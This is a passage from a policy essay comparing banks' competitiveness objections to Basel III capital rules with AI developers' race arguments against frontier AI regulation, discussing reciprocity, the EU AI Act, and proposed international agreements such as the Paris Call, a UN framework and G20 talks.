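Several governments went beyond the agreement. Switzerland required core capital of 10% of risk-weighted assets from its largest banks, compared with 7% under Basel III, and did so ahead of schedule. The United States set its leverage requirement at 5%, when the international minimum was 3%. Britain also wanted to exceed the standard, but most of its EU partners resisted. Haufler and Maier report that it could apply the rules early as long as its requirements were no higher than those of other member states. The European Commission had warned of the economic costs of a "race to the top". Britain later imposed extra buffers on its largest banks, including HSBC and Barclays.

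None of the three lost its place as a major banking center, and the American banks stayed more profitable than their European rivals. But higher capital didn't prevent every failure. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements in March 2023, but customers had lost confidence and were withdrawing their money. The Swiss government had to arrange a takeover by UBS with public support. In 2025 the government proposed rules that would require UBS to have about $26 billion more capital, and UBS objected that this would make it less competitive.

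## Is the AI argument the same as the banks' argument?

The two arguments share most of their steps. In both, companies that would have to obey a rule warn that it will benefit foreign rivals, and they count their own costs as the country's. The main difference is who the rival is. An American bank that loses a loan to a French one loses some profit, but if an American AI developer falls behind a Chinese one, the United States might also lose military power.

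| | Capital rules | Rules for frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who makes the claim | Big banks, their lobby groups, some governments | Some developers, their investors, the White House |
| Main rivals | Banks in friendly countries | Chinese developers and the Chinese state |
| Supposed loss | Business, jobs, a city's rank as a financial center | Technical lead, market share, military power |
| Who bears the risk | Deposit insurers, taxpayers, borrowers | Anyone a model harms, in any country |
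| Evidence of harm | Many crises, including 2008 | Tests, forecasts and some small incidents |
| Evidence on the cost of rules | Decades of data on lending and growth | Rough estimates of delay |
| Usual remedy | Lower the requirement, or wait for other countries | Drop the rule, block it or make it voluntary |

### What matches

Both industries count transfers as losses. A bank that has to replace debt with equity loses a tax deduction, but the government collects more tax. Similarly, if OpenAI had to pay American publishers for training data, the publishers would gain what OpenAI paid. The country loses only if the payment slows American AI down or sends customers to foreign developers.

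People in both industries also tend to underrate the rules their rivals face. Sacks was sure that China would not burden its own developers, even though it was already reviewing public chatbots before launch. American and European banks each complain that the other side faces looser rules, and each can cite a ratio that supports this. Sacks's mistake matters less than it seems, though, because China's reviews barely slow frontier research.

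The French, British and American governments also pointed to other countries' rules when they delayed or loosened their own capital requirements, or pressed for looser ones. Abiri sees the same pattern in AI and calls it "mutually assured deregulation". He argues that when one country races ahead, the others have a reason to do the same, and all of them end up more vulnerable. He cites the EU's 2025 plan to become a global leader in AI, which stresses competitiveness, and American pressure on allies to loosen their rules.

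That pattern is less complete in AI so far. China added rules in 2025 and 2026 while the US federal government was removing its own, and American states also added some. Britain's position looks more like the banking pattern. The government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). An international rule would be better for Britain because it would also bind foreign developers, but if every government waits for one, none of them will regulate.

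### Does the country gain when its developers win?

Admati and Hellwig asked whether a country benefits when its banks win business by imposing risks on the public, and concluded that it does not. The same question applies to AI developers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can earn an extra $200 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a month early. Skipping the test adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage in the United States. The developer can pay $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, so the public bears the other $40 billion.

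| Average result, $ million | Sales come from an American rival | Sales come from a Chinese rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's extra profit | +200 | +200 |
| American rival's lost profit | −200 | 0 |
| Developer's share of the damage | −100 | −100 |
| Public's share of the damage | −400 | −400 |
| Total for the United States | −500 | −300 |

The developer skips the test because it gains $100 million on average by doing so, even though the country loses in both cases. So far this is the same as the banks' bet. But a supporter of the race argument, unlike a banker, can also count the security value of having the model a month earlier. If that is worth more than $300 million, skipping the test is right for the country when the rival is Chinese. That amount is small compared with American military spending.

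Admati and Hellwig's answer therefore doesn't automatically apply to AI. But their question still shows that a supporter of the race argument has to prove a gain in security that outweighs the risk to the public, and a company's lost sales are not evidence of such a gain.

AI developers have no deposit insurance, but bankruptcy limits what they can pay, and a victim may not be able to show which model an attacker used. At a UN summit in November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that a developer should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica (2026). Such liability would bring the developer's choice closer to the public interest, up to the amount it could pay. It would also make the developer take foreign victims into account, whom a purely American calculation leaves out.

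### What makes the AI case stronger

A rival's success in AI can threaten a country's security in a way that a foreign bank's success rarely does, because a model that writes good software may also be good at breaking into an enemy's computers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned at the same summit that two countries and a small number of companies hold most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. This strengthens the race argument against rules that slow the development of abilities with military uses, but not against rules like Colorado's on bias in hiring software.

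A bank that loses customers because of a capital requirement can compete for them again next year. If a lead in AI compounds, a developer that falls behind may never catch up, and even a temporary rule could do permanent damage. This would be the most important difference between the two cases, but measurements of the lead so far don't confirm that it compounds.

AI risks also cross borders more easily than banking risks. If a foreign bank's reckless bet fails, its own country's taxpayers cover most of the losses. If a Chinese developer takes a risk that an American one has declined, Americans could still be among the victims.

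Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each create a 1% chance per year of an accident that would hurt both countries. An American rule that eliminates the American developer's risk cuts the total from about 2% to 1%, but it achieves nothing if the Chinese developer responds by doubling its own risk. A rule that covered both would remove the whole 2%. The example partly supports the race argument, because a rule for one country is worth less than it would be in banking, but it is a better argument for an agreement than for having no rule.

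### What makes it weaker

A capital requirement raises the cost of every loan while in force, whereas incident reports hardly delay an AI developer's next model. Light AI rules may therefore burden developers less than capital rules burden banks, although requiring a license before training would be a far heavier burden.

Some AI rules, such as a requirement to guard model weights against theft, also protect the US lead over China. Capital requirements have no similar effect, because a rival can't gain a bank's business by copying its files.

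The worst possible harm is also greater with AI, since economies eventually recover from banking crises. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. This estimate is one person's judgment, and experts disagree widely about the risk. But anyone who takes even a much lower figure seriously should demand a large gain in security before accepting more risk.

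AI companies are also more divided than the banks were. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI made the fullest version of the race argument in 2025, wrote in September 2026 that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness," a kind of statement bank executives seldom made about capital requirements.

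### No 2008 for AI

Economists can estimate what a banking crisis costs and how much extra capital lowers the chance of one. Nobody can make similar estimates for AI, because no AI disaster on that scale has happened. The closest thing to data comes from smaller incidents. On November 30, for example, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work.

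Supporters of the race argument can fairly object to accepting a known burden for an unknown benefit. Critics can answer that Britain's light supervision of banks also looked successful until 2008. Neither side can settle this with data, but the lack of data helps developers in a political debate, because a company can count the days a rule delays it, while nobody can point to the accidents the rule prevented. Banking rules became much stricter after a crisis that voters remembered, but voters have no similar memory of an AI crisis.

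Banks greatly overestimated the drop in lending that higher capital requirements would cause. AI developers may forecast better than banks, but discounting their warnings is reasonable until they publish the estimates behind them.

### Making foreign companies follow the same rule

Bank regulators have a partial answer to the complaint that strict rules favor foreign banks. Under an arrangement called reciprocity, a country's capital requirement covers all lending in its territory, including lending by foreign banks, whose own supervisors enforce it. If Sweden raises its requirement, a German bank needs more capital for its loans to Swedish companies.

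Basel III makes reciprocity compulsory only for the countercyclical buffer, which is extra capital that a country can demand during a credit boom. The buffer ranges from 0% to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Each bank's own buffer is an average of the rates *b* in the countries where its borrowers are, weighted by the share *w* of its lending (adjusted for risk) in each:

buffer = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Suppose Sweden sets a buffer rate of 2%. A German bank with 30% of its lending in Sweden, and the rest in countries with no buffer, needs an extra 0.6% of capital. A Swedish bank that lends only at home needs the full 2%. But if the two compete for a loan in Sweden, it would add the same amount to either bank's buffer, so the rule favors neither.

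Reciprocity doesn't apply to loans to governments or to other banks, and other countries may ignore any part of the buffer above 2.5%. EU countries can ask each other to reciprocate some other buffers, but agreeing is mostly voluntary. Minimum capital ratios and the surcharges on the largest banks depend mainly on where a bank is based, unless it lends through a separate local subsidiary. Most of the fight over Basel III was about those requirements, so reciprocity resolves only a small part of it.

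An AI law can get a similar result without help from foreign supervisors if it covers every model on the market. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If Congress copied this approach for safety tests, a Chinese developer would have to pass the same test as OpenAI before selling to American customers, so the test would give the Chinese developer no advantage in that market.

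The test wouldn't have to give Chinese developers an advantage in other markets either. If the law applied only to sales in the United States, an American developer could sell its model in Brazil while American officials were still testing it. The law would then protect Americans less, because someone in Brazil could use the model against them. A requirement to get a license before training can't treat both countries' developers alike, since American officials can stop a training run in Texas but not one in Hangzhou.

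A law that applies to sales also misses any model that isn't for sale in the country. China's armed forces could use a model made only for them, and any developer could use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. The EU's act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes and generally doesn't cover research before release. Military and unreleased models matter most to people who fear military defeat or a lead that compounds. The comparison with banks fails here because a bank that lends nothing in Sweden poses little direct danger to Swedish borrowers, while a model that isn't for sale in America can still attack American computers.

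American officials could regulate some uses of Chinese open-weight models. Admati and Hellwig argued that supervisors could greatly reduce the danger from unregulated lenders by using their powers over activities in their own territory. Likewise, American officials could set rules for the American cloud companies and businesses that run a Chinese open-weight model, even if its developer ignores American rules. They could do much less about a criminal who runs the model on a private machine.

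### Could countries agree on a minimum?

The Basel accord of 1988 set a capital requirement of 8%, which supervisors could check against a bank's accounts. Only a small group of countries had to agree on it, and access to the New York and London markets gave Japan a reason to join. Even so, the Basel Committee took 13 years from its first meeting in 1975 to reach the accord.

AI had no such agreement in late 2026, but it had several proposals. In September, leaders of more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France was not among them. On November 9, France, eight other countries and nine companies signed a different declaration, the Paris Call. The United States and China did not sign. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or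 any Chinese developer, according to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to have a way to shut down the models they control, even during training and internal use, which a law on sales would not cover. But the text asks developers to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and it lets each country's authorities set or recognize their own safety standards. It contains no common minimum like the banks' 8%. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

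President Macron said two weeks later that 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to enter markets. The declaration doesn't include this condition, but it resembles the pressure that brought Japan into the Basel accord. If enough large markets adopted it, American and Chinese developers would face the same minimum there, even if their governments hadn't signed.

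Guterres wants an agreement among all UN members. On November 23 he asked them to start discussing a framework with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants the framework within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that governments must hold AI companies to account as they do the makers of aircraft and medicines.

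A UN agreement could include both the United States and China, and it would give a voice to countries that have had none. Of the countries at the UN's first global dialogue on AI governance in July, 111 had never taken part in any discussion of it. But a body that large is slow to settle the details of technical tests, and Secretary-General Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

The membership of the G20 is closer to what Basel had, since it is small and includes both rivals. Britain takes over its presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

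- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

A regulator can't check a model against these goals as they stand. Britain's AI Security Institute planned to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The institute already tests American and Chinese models, so it could help supply the common measurements an agreement would need. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists four obstacles: American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable.

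The United States and China are also talking directly. They held their first AI dialogue in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington that month, Xi called for keeping AI under human control and Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree*).

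Before that second dialogue, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods doesn't reduce the relative delay of an American rule, because it doesn't oblige China to test anything. It could still be a first step toward a common test, since the two countries would first have to agree on how to run one.

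The political scientist Sarah Kreps is doubtful about anything more ambitious. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together.

Anyone who opposes an American testing rule only because China wouldn't match it has good reason to want these talks to go further. Xi's statement in Washington committed him to very little. The administration could propose a specific rule for both countries, such as the same 30-day test before release, to find out how serious he was.
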